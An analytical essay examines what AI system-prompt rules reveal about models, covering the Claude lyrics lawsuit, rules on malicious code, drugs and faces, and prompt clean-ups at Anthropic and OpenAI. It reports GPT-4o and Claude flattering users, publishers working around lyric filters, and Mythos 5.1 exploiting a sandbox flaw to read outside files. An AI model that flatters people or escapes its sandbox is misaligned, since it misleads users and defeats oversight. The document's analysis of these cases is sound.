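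The publishers say that Claude also copies lyrics unasked. According to Music Business Worldwide, when investigators in the first case asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, Claude returned the lyrics of "American Pie". Sony and Warner Chappell add that Claude often includes the lyrics when asked for a song's chords. These examples are closer to a quirk, since the user wanted a new song or only the chords. But the publishers chose them to support a lawsuit, and "American Pie" is about Holly's death, so the song closely matched the request even though the request didn't name it.

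Nobody has published a good estimate of how often each kind of copying occurs. Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 5 million conversations from a six-month period. Anthropic found that more than 83 per cent of the requests that produced the disputed lyrics came from the publishers or their representatives, who were often trying to get past the filters. This suggests that ordinary users rarely obtained those lyrics, but Anthropic is the defendant in the case. The guardrails were also on, so the analysis doesn't measure what Claude would do without them.

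Copying that users didn't request would matter most when they want new songs. The publishers' lawyer said that Claude received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. If one in a hundred of these had returned somebody else's song, Claude would have made nearly 1,200 unrequested copies. The court has also had trouble distinguishing requested from unrequested copying. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Lee said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026).

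Whether a model recites lyrics only on request or also unasked matters to anyone who uses it without the rule. Suppose that, without the rule, one conversation in 1,000 includes a request for copyrighted lyrics and the model complies nine times out of ten, while it recites lyrics unasked in one in 100,000 of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would recite lyrics about 900 times on request and 10 times unasked. A company building a tax assistant could leave the rule out and probably never notice, but a company building a karaoke app would notice quickly. If the model had a habit of reciting lyrics unasked, it would show up in both products.

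The difference also affects which solution the developer would want. OpenAI wanted to remove the goblins through training, but Anthropic needs Claude to keep much of what it knows about songs so that it can follow the rule. Claude has to recognise a famous song that a user pastes in line by line, know roughly when it came out, and describe or analyse it for a user who has been refused the lyrics. It also has to recognise Sonic from "blue hedgehog". Breunig expects the next model to make hotfixes unnecessary. There is less reason to expect that for this rule, so it may stay in place unless Anthropic gets a licence from the publishers.

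A prompt rule also cannot meet every legal objection to memorised lyrics. The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics* reports that a Munich court has held that memorising lyrics inside a model is itself a form of copying. Under that view, a company could infringe copyright even if its model never recited a line.

We can infer different things about the model from the rule depending on which layer of the prompt it is in. The leaked search instructions from 2025 covered lyrics in search results, which a model could copy without having memorised a word. The published core prompt is for chats without web search, so any lyrics there must come from the model's weights or from the user. The September rule is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic believes Fable 5.1 can recite some copyrighted lyrics from memory and would often do so if asked. It doesn't show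 how many songs the model can recite or how accurately, and a cautious lawyer could want the same rule for a model that had memorised very few.

### Policy on opinions, faces and the company itself

A company can also want a rule that no law requires, such as one based on its own policy on contested opinions. Willison quotes an essay in which Anthropic argues that models pick up opinions in training, so training a model to deny having any would make it seem more objective than it is. In the Claude 4 prompt, the company had Claude treat questions about its own consciousness as open, without definitely claiming or denying that it has experiences. A company with a different philosophy could have the same model flatly deny having them. Anthropic's and xAI's instructions on politics differ widely, and a reader can learn much more from them about the companies than about their models. Anthropic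 asked Claude 3 for careful answers on controversial topics, while xAI described Grok as unafraid to offend the politically correct.

Rules about faces resemble the lyrics rule. Anthropic's published 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the model to respond as if it were completely face blind and never to name a person from their face. If the user said who was in a photograph, Claude could discuss that person without confirming the match. The words "as if" suggest that the model could recognise at least some people. Like reciting a song on request, recognising a film star when a user asks is not a quirk. Anthropic may have written the rule because of privacy law, the risk of stalking, or both.

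Companies also limit what their assistants say about them. In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic instructed Claude to answer questions about its price or message limits by saying it didn't know and giving the address of the support site. Willison interprets this as a way to stop Claude from making up details. The rule may partly be a patch for that tendency, but models also make up details about many other companies. Anthropic has a special interest in its own prices because it would have to deal with any customer who had relied on a wrong one.

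The clearest case of a rule that protected particular people is the February 2025 line in Grok's system prompt that had it ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI added the line on their own, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this account.

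If Babuschkin was right, the line was one employee's guess about what the company would want. Otherwise, it was a company policy that xAI preferred not to acknowledge. The line suggests that Grok had been using sources critical of Musk and Trump, since there would have been little reason to exclude them otherwise. But that is a fault only to someone who wants to protect the two men. Five months later, xAI had to write a rule for the opposite problem, when Grok 4 began looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

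## When does a rule guard against something that has not happened?

A developer can write a rule before anything has gone wrong. The main argument for doing so is that expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a very rare event can matter more than a daily nuisance if it is severe enough.

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that works directly on users' files. Without a rule, the assistant wrongly deletes a user's work in one session in a million, and the average loss is $20,000. The expected loss is 2 cents a session. The assistant also rambles in one session in five, which wastes about a cent's worth of the user's time, for an expected loss of about 0.2 cents a session. Although almost no user will ever experience a deletion, deletions cost about ten times as much as rambling overall.

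Suppose a firm rule against deleting files without permission would prevent 80 per cent of these accidents, saving 1.6 cents a session. The rule also makes the assistant stop and ask when the user obviously wanted the file deleted, and those interruptions cost 0.5 cents a session, so the rule is worth having. If the average loss were only $200, the rule would save 0.016 cents a session and the company should leave it out.

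The company will probably have to make this decision without having seen a deletion. If it tests 10,000 sessions before launch, it will see about 2,000 cases of rambling but has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no deletions. If it sees none, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Deletions at that rate would cost an average of $6 a session.

The same argument could justify rules against any number of imaginary disasters, and every rule has drawbacks, so a developer needs a reason to worry about a particular one. The developer may know what malicious users are likely to ask for or what its product could break, or it may have seen another company's model fail.

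### Misuse by users

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025) reproduces the May 2025 prompt for Claude 4, which forbids Claude to write malicious code such as ransomware and viruses, or to explain such code even if the user claims an educational purpose. Breunig (2025) calls this a new guardrail, since the previous model's prompt had ruled out help with biological and nuclear weapons. The passage he quotes as new starts just after the basic ban, so the ban may be older and Anthropic may have added only the detail.

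The rule is mainly about users. Willison reads the words "even if the person seems to have a good reason" as an attempt to preempt jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its restrictions. A model that wrote ransomware for a criminal would be doing what he asked, just as it would if it recited song lyrics on request, and the harm would come from how he used the ransomware.

Most people who ask about malicious code are probably students, programmers or security staff, so a broad ban deprives them of useful help. Anthropic's October 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more permissive and said Claude should help with describing hackers' tactics "for educational purposes". Describing a tactic is safer than writing the code for it, so the two prompts don't directly contradict each other, but by the time of the later ban Anthropic had clearly become less willing to accept education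 as a reason.

Anthropic later acknowledged this drawback in the prompt itself, when it rewrote the rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 29 September and 19 November 2025. The new version lets Claude explain that such work is "not currently permitted in claude.ai even for legitimate purposes" and suggest that the user send feedback. So Anthropic knew that the rule would turn away honest users, and evidently thought it was worth having anyway.

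The mention of claude.ai also suggests that the rule is not meant to correct a quirk, since a quirk can appear in any product that uses the model and this restriction is for Anthropic's own chat product. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes a similar case. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has additional safety measures for abilities that serve both defence and attack, and only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.1 without them. These measures may be filters that are separate from the prompt. Even so, when a company restricts the same weights for only one group of users, its concern is with the users.

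The drug rule in Fable 5.1's prompt guards against two opposite dangers. Without guidance, a model might give somebody a dangerous dose, but under a simple ban it might refuse to help somebody whose friend has stopped breathing. Either mistake could be fatal, so both deserve attention even if they are very rare. Under the rule, Claude must not help anyone make or distribute illegal drugs, and it must decline to give specific instructions for taking them. But it "can and should" describe dangerous interactions, the signs of an overdose and when to get help. For other information, it can direct the user to three established harm-reduction sites.

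Fable 5's prompt probably had some version of this paragraph, although Willison says it is new. He had another company's model summarise the differences between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts, and the summary described the drug guidance as "reframed". The Opus 4 prompt mentions addiction but doesn't discuss illegal drugs, so Willison also goes too far in saying that Claude's prompts have always had sections about illegal substances. He checked every earlier Claude prompt on record with a script and found that the Fable 5.1 prompt was the first to contain web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites.

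Anthropic may have learned the drug paragraph's fine distinctions from conversations that went badly, but a harm-reduction specialist could also have drafted them without reading any conversations with Claude. Anthropic also expanded a similarly detailed passage in Fable 5.1's prompt about which financial details are sensitive, and Breunig infers that such requests had caused enough incidents to warrant a rewrite.

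A rule about a severe harm also need not mean that training has failed. Fable 5.1's prompt gained a line forbidding Claude to tell people that self-harm works or helps them, even when they say it does. Breunig is sure that Anthropic also trains against this and calls the line an extra nudge. If training left one such statement in every 100,000 conversations about self-harm, and the line halved that rate, it would prevent 50 statements in 10 million conversations, enough to justify adding a sentence. However, Breunig thinks the model's trained tendency to please people works against safety here. If he is right and Anthropic had seen this happen, the precaution is also a patch for an observed problem.

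### Accidents with large losses

A model can also do serious damage when the user means no harm. Claude Code can change and delete files on a programmer's computer, so a mistake can destroy work that has no other copy. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) explains that when the company first released Claude Code, it had to be sure of avoiding worst cases "such as deleting files". The company therefore gave the model particularly strong guidance that "might not always be true".

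Anthropic therefore wrote some rules more firmly than it believed them. This makes sense when one mistake does much more harm than the other. If the assistant hesitates to clear a directory that the user wants cleared, the user loses a few seconds, but if it wrongly clears one, the user may lose weeks of work. A rule could still be worth having even if it gives the wrong answer for most deletions.

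Anthropic does not say in the statement whether Claude Code had deleted anyone's files before the company wrote the guidance. The example it quotes concerns much less harmful behavior. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default, keep any comment to one short line, and create no planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic says that without such guardrails, its older models would have written incorrect comments "in many cases". That failure is frequent and fairly harmless, and a rule against it looks like a patch.

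Anthropic has put two different reasons for strong rules under one heading: the severity of deleting files and the frequency of problems with comments. It wrote both rules as firm instructions, so someone reading the old prompt could have mistaken either kind for the other. Anthropic has since removed many of these constraints for newer models because their judgement is better.

### A failure at another company

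Claude 4's rule against opening a reply with praise may be a precaution against a problem seen in another company's model. Anthropic published the rule on 22 May 2025, 24 days after OpenAI began withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. A few days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account, saying the updated model had also urged people to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. The model's memory of earlier chats made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

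OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its pre-launch checks. The staff who tried the new model by hand didn't flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite their concerns and has since said that this was the wrong decision.

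On the night of 27 April 2025, OpenAI added a line against flattery to ChatGPT's prompt to patch a problem that had already appeared. The same line would have been a precaution if OpenAI had added it in March, and someone who saw only the prompt could not have told which it was.

The episode also led OpenAI to take flattery more seriously. It said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and about 500 million people used the product every week at the time. Empty praise for a birthday poem is harmless, but it could be disastrous for someone who has decided to stop taking medicine. OpenAI decided that personality problems should be able to block a launch, as other safety risks already could.

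Any company that trains models on people's ratings can end up rewarding agreeable answers, so GPT-4o's failure made a similar failure in Claude seem more likely. Breunig credits the episode with inspiring the Claude 4 rule and thinks Anthropic had no time left to train against the behaviour. Willison connects the rule to language models' general tendency to flatter, and mentions ChatGPT as a recent example. Neither cites a statement from Anthropic about why it wrote the rule.

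Evidence that Claude itself had the habit comes from before and after that prompt. In July 2024, ten months earlier, the "Certainly" rule for Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed "Great!" among the openings to avoid. That rule corrected a habit from training, so Claude's tendency to open with an affirmation did not come from GPT-4o. However, "Great!" can express willingness to start a task, which is different from telling users that their question is profound.

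A more direct measurement dates from 2026. Willison's *32 posts tagged “ai-personality”* quotes an analysis that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations with Claude. The classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, speak frankly and keep its praise in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of the conversations, with higher rates in two subject areas. This shows that Claude models sometimes flatter people, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude 4 would have opened with praise in May 2025, because the analysis came later and measured something broader.

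By 5 August 2025, Anthropic had added much broader instructions to the Opus 4 prompt. Claude was to evaluate people's theories critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them", and to give honest feedback even when it was unwelcome. The model's identifier had not changed since May, and Amodei has said that Anthropic does not change a model's weights without introducing a new model. So the model had almost certainly stayed the same while Anthropic's knowledge of it, or its view of what mattered, had changed. The public had been using Opus 4 for those ten weeks, and Anthropic may well have found that the model agreed too easily.

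The wording of the May rule is slight evidence that it was written for a problem somebody had seen. OpenAI described a model that validated doubts and encouraged rash decisions, and a company guarding against that would naturally write a rule about agreement, as Anthropic did by August. But the May rule covers only the opening of a reply, and it lists adjectives such as "fascinating" and "profound" that a person might collect from real transcripts. Those transcripts could have come from Claude, but the rule's author could also have been thinking of ChatGPT.

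Breunig could be right about the cause and the rule could still be a patch. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o may have led Anthropic to test Claude 4 for flattery, and the tests may have found some. The rule would then meet every condition for a patch. This seems at least as likely as Anthropic writing the rule purely in response to the news. We still don't know whether Anthropic ran such a test before 22 May, or how often Claude 4 would have opened with praise without the rule.

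### Failures that only testers have seen

Testing before release makes it harder to separate patches from precautions. In *Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, the blogger lennxa concludes from the prompt's wording that Anthropic had revised it over many tests, as Askell advises. Such tests can cover situations that no user has been in. If a tester invents a request for ransomware and the model complies, a rule written in response is both a precaution against what users might ask and a reaction to the model's actual failure.

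A single failure in testing is also weak evidence about ordinary use. Suppose testers run 5,000 difficult sessions with our coding assistant and it wrongly deletes a file in one of them. The best estimate of the rate is 1 in 5,000, but with only one case the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000. The testers also chose those sessions to provoke mistakes. If only one ordinary session in 1,000 is as difficult as the test sessions, the best estimate for ordinary use falls to 1 in 5 million. The company has observed the behaviour and has good reason to write a rule, but it would be misleading to say the assistant has a habit of deleting files.

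At the other extreme, OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they tried the model in Codex. Anyone who used it without the rule for long enough would probably have seen one too.

Some failures in Anthropic's published findings on Mythos 5.1 are much harder to classify. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It also found some questionable actions, aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's monitored responses. At that rate, a person who received 20 responses a day would wait at least 500 days, on average, to see one, while a company that served 10 million responses a day could have up to 1,000 cases daily. A rule against these actions would be a patch for something Anthropic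 had seen repeatedly, yet most users could remove the rule and never notice a difference.

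## When is a rule left over from an earlier model or copied from elsewhere?

A rule written to correct a model's habit stops being useful when the company switches to a model without that habit, but it stays in the prompt until somebody deletes it. Deleting a rule safely takes far more evidence than adding one, so leftover rules tend to build up in system prompts.

Suppose the assistant in a recipe app tells a user with diabetes to change their insulin dose. One such answer is reason enough for the developer to add a rule against medical advice, which takes five minutes to write. A year later the app runs on a newer model, and the rule may no longer be needed. If the old model gave medical advice once in 200 answers, the developer would have to remove the rule and see about 600 answers without medical advice to be 95 per cent confident that the new model gives it less often. Checking 50 rules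 this way, one at a time, would take 30,000 answers. The developer also has little reason to risk deleting the rule, because colleagues will blame them if the advice comes back, and nobody gets into trouble for leaving in an unnecessary sentence.

Leftovers can quickly outnumber working rules. Suppose a company adds ten patches for every new model and never deletes any, and half of the rules still needed become unnecessary with each new model. By the fifth model, the prompt has 50 rules, of which about 19 are still needed and 31 are leftovers, even though every rule began as a patch. Anyone who took each rule as a sign of the current model's habits would be wrong about most of them.

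### How much developers delete

Developers seem to add much more than they remove. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced the prompts inside 243 open-source projects up to August 2024. Of the edits to instructions and constraints in those prompts, 51 per cent added something and 13 per cent removed something. Developers also forgot to update related text. One developer cut the amount of code a model should write at a time from 400 lines to 150, but left in a later request for "the next 400 lines".

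Instruction files for coding agents grow in a similar way. Software projects keep these files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, alongside their code, and the agent reads them together with its system prompt. They contain the same kind of rules but are not strictly system prompts, because the project writes them rather than the company that runs the agent. *Agent READMEs* (2025) covers 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects and reports that they grow by small additions, with negligible deletions.

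*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a study by Chakrabarti of 1,867 projects, in which the average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. The older an instruction was, the less likely developers were to delete it. We would expect this if people were afraid to touch old rules, though some old rules must have survived because they were good.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw the same thing happen in his own files. He uses AI agents for his job search and language study, and his policy was to turn any mistake likely to recur into a written rule or an automatic check. In six weeks his rules grew from 4,921 words to 15,122, even though he cut them by about a third halfway through.

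The companies that make coding agents prune more. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) installed 1,886 releases of five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code and the independent OpenCode) and recorded the first request that each release sent to its model. They split the instructions into roughly sentence-length pieces and found that, over the whole period, developers removed nearly as many pieces (2,751) as they added (3,108). But between five and ten releases account for half of all the editing in each agent, and 71 per cent of releases changed no instruction or tool. A leftover could therefore stay in one of these prompts for months before a large clean-up removed it.

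### How often developers record a reason

It's much easier to delete a rule if you know why somebody wrote it. A developer who finds a note about a fault in last year's model can test the current model for that fault instead of guessing what deleting the rule might break.

Most developers leave little record of why they changed a prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 931 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a set of changes, from commits that altered a prompt. Only 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were generic, such as "Update prompts". The other 62, about 7 per cent of the total, gave some detail about the change, but some of these gave no reason for it.

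Instructions written for coding agents usually don't include the reason for them. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found agent instruction files in about a quarter of them. He had language models divide the files into single statements and label each one. About 74 per cent of the instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8 per cent of the projects with such files cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in them. These figures are approximate because the models' labels for what an instruction was about often differed from his own.

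Paixão and colleagues found better records when they looked beyond commit messages. They grouped the changes in the four agents with public code into 496 units, mostly pull requests, which are proposals that other developers review before accepting. For each unit they looked for a reason in the proposal, its discussion and any linked bug reports. In 236 units (48 per cent), somebody had explained the change to the instructions or tools. In another 208, somebody had explained only the accompanying program change, such as a new feature, and in the remaining 52 nobody had given a reason.

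The reasons also give a rough idea of how common patches are. Of the 496 units, 150 (30 per cent) cited the model's behaviour. One Gemini CLI change, for example, was meant to stop the agent from changing files when a user had only asked a question. But the 150 also include cases where developers steered the model towards something they preferred without having seen a fault, and some of the 52 unexplained units may have been patches. A unit can also contain many rules or only a change to a tool, so we can't treat 30 per cent as the share of rules that are patches. Still, the figures suggest that most changes have some other recorded reason, even in coding agents, whose developers watch the model's behaviour closely.

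Developers also gave a direct reason for the new wording in nearly all the units about model behaviour, but gave none in most of the units about new features. The well-explained changes therefore make patches look more common than they are, as do companies' public explanations.

### Claude Code loses 80 per cent of its prompt

The largest documented clean-up was in July 2026, when Anthropic announced it had removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company reported "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

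Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code and noticed that a single request often contained conflicting instructions. For example, one instruction might be to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another not to add comments. The conflicts arose because different people wrote the system prompt, the user's request and any skills (packages of instructions that the agent loads for particular tasks). Anthropic says Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

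One of the rules Anthropic removed barred all but the shortest code comments. The replacement tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Claude should now comment more in a heavily commented project than in one with few or no comments, whereas the old rule set the same limit for every project. The new rule relies on Claude to recognize the difference.

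Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's policy on comments changed five times. The strictest version, which banned all comments unless the user asked for them, appears in 186 of the 493 releases they recorded. The rule Anthropic quotes as the old one is milder, so the company had probably begun to relax its policy well before the clean-up.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. Wu said that when the team went through every instruction in the system prompt, it found some that were right about 90 per cent of the time and wrong otherwise. For instance, the prompt had told Claude always to verify a change to a website's interface, which wastes time when the user only wants to replace one word. Shihipar added that Claude reacts very strongly to being told not to do something, and that a prohibition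 in the system prompt can confuse it if the user later asks for what was prohibited.

The cut also covered Opus 4.8, but older models still get the full text. Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model, which should also help prevent a repeat of April's mistake, when word limits meant for Opus 4.7 were applied to two other models. The rules in today's long prompt are therefore ones that Anthropic still considers useful for the models that receive them, though they would have been leftovers in a prompt for Fable 5.

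Anthropic cut 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt, but much of that text was not rules, so the figure does not show what share of the rules were leftovers. Anthropic removed examples and repeated descriptions of tools, and it moved guidance on code review and verification into skills, where Claude can still find it. The company has not said how much of the 80 per cent consisted of rules, or how many of those rules it deleted rather than moved.

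The rest of what Claude Code sends to the model has also grown. In the latest release that Paixão and colleagues recorded, from August 2026, the system prompt made up 13 per cent of the request. Tool descriptions made up 77 per cent and had nearly tripled in length since the first release. Some of these descriptions contain rules, so a shorter system prompt does not necessarily mean that the model receives fewer rules.

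### What "no measurable loss" leaves out

The result on coding evaluations is decent evidence that the new models can program as well without the old text, but weaker evidence about everything else. Wu told Willison that the team optimises mainly for capability, by giving Claude a full description of a task and checking whether it fixes the bugs and passes the tests. The team is still building evaluations for behaviour that annoys people, such as telling a user it's time to go to sleep, or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. She said these evaluations do not cover everything.

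An evaluation based on tests wouldn't show whether Fable 5 still writes comments as badly as the older models did, because comments don't affect how a program runs. Code with a wrong comment on every line passes the same tests as code with none. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day and would probably have noticed bad comments, which is a separate reason to believe the habit behind the comment rule has gone.

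Rules against rare accidents, such as deleting the wrong file, are even harder to check, because an evaluation with a few thousand tasks will probably never trigger one. Rules about tone are hard to check because a coding evaluation may not score tone at all. An evaluation that shows no loss without these rules would therefore be a poor reason to delete them.

Removing so many rules at once also limits what can be concluded from the result. If some of the deleted rules had helped the model and others had hindered it by about the same amount, the total score would not have changed, and Anthropic would have lost some useful rules without knowing which. Testing the rules one by one would have revealed this but taken far longer.

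OpenAI reports a larger effect from shortening prompts. In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, it says leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests and cut token use by 41 to 66 per cent. If that holds more widely, old text can do real harm, but we can't tell from these results how much harm came from outdated rules, because the leaner versions dropped repeated instructions and examples and often had simpler tool descriptions.

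Some evidence also suggests that extra text does little damage. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment by McMillan with 1,650 coding sessions, in which neither the length of an instruction file nor conflicts within it had a statistically significant effect on how well agents followed instructions. McMillan's result and OpenAI's could both be right, because an agent might follow an instruction just as reliably but take longer or produce worse code. If leftover rules do little visible harm, that would help explain why people leave them in.

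### OpenAI's advice to start again

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers against "carrying over every instruction from an older prompt stack". Older prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. OpenAI says that with GPT-5.5, such detail can add noise, limit the solutions the model considers, or make its answers mechanical.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI wants developers to start with the smallest prompt that works and then adjust it using representative examples. A developer who does this needs a reason to put each old rule back, whereas normally a rule stays unless someone can show that the product is safe without it.

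A fresh start works well for patches, because a common habit will soon reappear in the examples, but it works badly for precautions and legal rules. Representative examples will contain few or no attempts to extract song lyrics, and probably no accidental deletions. A developer who followed the advice mechanically would therefore drop these rules, and would take longer to notice that they were missing than with any other kind.

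### Which leftovers are evidence about an earlier model

A leftover rule that began as a patch is still evidence of a quirk, but in an older model. Claude Code's comment rule is an example, since older models often got comments wrong. Anthropic also explains why it had included some of the other text it cut, and few of those reasons point to a bad habit.

| Old text in Claude Code's prompt | Why Anthropic had it | What it suggests about older models |
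|---|---|---|
| Few or no code comments | They often wrote incorrect comments | A bad habit |
| Tool instructions in both the system prompt and the tool description | They sometimes needed to read an instruction twice | Trouble following long prompts |
| Examples of how to use tools | Examples were the standard way to teach tool use | A need for guidance |
| Detailed advice on code review in every conversation | Claude Code was less good at loading advice when a task required it | A limit of the product as much as the model |

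The last three rows describe things the older models couldn't do well, which are not quirks. OpenAI's remark that earlier models needed more help is also about ability. A rule left over from a prompt for such a model is evidence that the company once had a weaker model, which we already knew.

Other leftover rules are not evidence about any model. A rule that a developer wrote as a precaution against a danger that has passed, or that a lawyer requested under a contract that has ended, may describe something no model ever did. A leftover can also be a rule that was removed and later returned, as when an update at xAI brought back Grok's old instructions in July 2025.

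### Replaying old failures

The most direct way to test whether a rule is left over is to recreate the situation that prompted it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this with five failures from his own records. For each one, he restored his files to their state before the fix, made a second copy with only the fix added, and gave an agent the original task three times in each copy.

One of these tests was of a written rule that told agents to check the newest entry in a log first. He had added it after an agent quoted an old decision without noticing that a later entry reversed it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the newest entry in all six runs, including the three without the rule. The rule looks like a leftover, but three runs are not many, since a model that made the mistake half the time would still avoid it in all three one time in eight. The original mistakes had also happened with other models and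 tools, so Sonnet 5.5 may never have had the habit.

Another test covered a rule he had added because agents were overestimating how long simple jobs would take. The rule gave more realistic times. Sonnet 5.5 refused the task for an unrelated reason, but the older Sonnet 4.5 accepted it. It overestimated by at least a factor of two in two of three runs without the rule and two of three with it. With so few runs, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, some rules that look like leftovers may never have worked on any model, and you can't tell from their wording whether they did.

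Two of the other tests provide no evidence about written rules. In one, both copies kept a ban on long dashes because he was testing an automatic check that rejects such dashes. In the other, no agent tried the destructive command that the safeguard was meant to block. Sonnet 5.5 repeated the old failure only in the remaining test, where, without an automatic check, it left outdated numbers in the documentation in all three runs. He attributes this to the files changing all the time, which a better model doesn't prevent.

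The main set of 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, the 600 answers our recipe app's developer needs would cost around $70. For common failures, the evidence is probably cheaper than most people assume, provided somebody wrote down what went wrong. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording, with each rule, the model version that made it necessary and a date for retesting it.

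### Blocks that vendors publish for others to paste

A new product's prompt can contain boilerplate from the first day, because AI companies publish guides with ready-made blocks of instructions that developers can paste into any product.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a block that tells the model to make independent tool calls in parallel, for example by reading three files at once. Anthropic says that its latest models already do this most of the time without prompting, and that the block raises the rate to nearly 100 per cent. So finding the block in a product's prompt does not show that the model tends to read files one at a time. The developer may have wanted the higher rate, or may have copied the block because it was in the guide.

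Another block discourages excessive markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. It asks for flowing paragraphs and permits lists only in certain cases. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so keeping the block on that model can remove structure that the answer needs. The company recommends deleting the block or replacing it with a shorter rule.

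The guide's block on web design goes further and states a habit outright. It begins "You tend to converge toward generic" designs, then lists overused fonts and purple gradients. Anthropic offers the block in a passage about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but the block itself doesn't mention Claude, so it could be copied unchanged into a product built on another company's model. There it would look like clear evidence of a quirk in that model, even if nobody had checked whether the model overuses purple.

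A copied block may well describe the current model accurately, because language models learn from much of the same text and share many habits, so a description of one will often fit another. But the block shows only that somebody once saw the habit in some model. It is weak evidence that the current model has the habit, and no evidence that the product's developer saw it.

Anthropic asks developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it again before using it with another. For one block, on children's medicine doses, Anthropic's guide has four versions for different models, and Anthropic tells developers to paste the right one "exactly as written". Only one version has a sentence about users who mention emotional distress and ask about a medicine's dose. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The sentence may be a patch for one model, but if a company pasted that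 version and later changed models without changing the text, the sentence would be left over from the earlier model.

OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 also includes example prompt blocks, two of which describe complete personalities, one steady and one playful. OpenAI calls its examples starting points and tells developers to adapt them. If several unrelated system prompts suddenly asked for an "approachable, steady, and direct" assistant, their developers might have reached the same view independently, or they might have taken the wording from this guide.

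### Copying between products

The clearest measurements of copying between products' prompts come from coding agents. Paixão and colleagues compared the instructions of five coding agents at the end of each month and counted the passages that appeared word for word in more than one. In June 2025, 87 per cent of OpenCode's passages matched Claude Code's. Between September and December, up to 90 per cent matched Codex's instead. Qwen Code started as a version of Gemini CLI and later adopted Claude Code's guidance on to-do lists and memory, which made up 31 per cent of its passages in April 2026.

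So Alibaba's model was receiving instructions that Anthropic had written for Claude. In the experiment, the researchers ran every OpenCode release with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the June 2025 release sent that model instructions mostly identical to Claude Code's. Real users at the time would have chosen other models, because GPT-5 did not exist yet. No rule in that release can therefore have been a response to GPT-5's behaviour.

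Some copied text is easy to recognise because it only makes sense in the original product. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code both sometimes insert a reply written by developers, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", into the conversation as though the model had written it. Qwen Code most likely inherited this reply from Gemini CLI. Anyone who thought the words were the model's could conclude that two companies' models had the same chatty habit.

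This copying was mostly temporary. By August 2026, at least 95 per cent of each agent's passages appeared in none of the other four, and six of the ten pairs of agents had never shared an identical passage of 30 characters or more. Developers of new products seem to copy heavily and then rewrite what they copied. A rule is therefore more likely to be boilerplate in a new product than in one its developers have had a year to revise.

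Word-for-word copying is much less common in the instruction files that projects write for their agents. Zarzycki found that 3.4 per cent of projects with such files shared a whole paragraph with at least two other owners, and that 1 per cent had files almost identical to someone else's. These counts exclude reworded text and copying between only two owners, so the true rate is higher. One set of general guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 projects.

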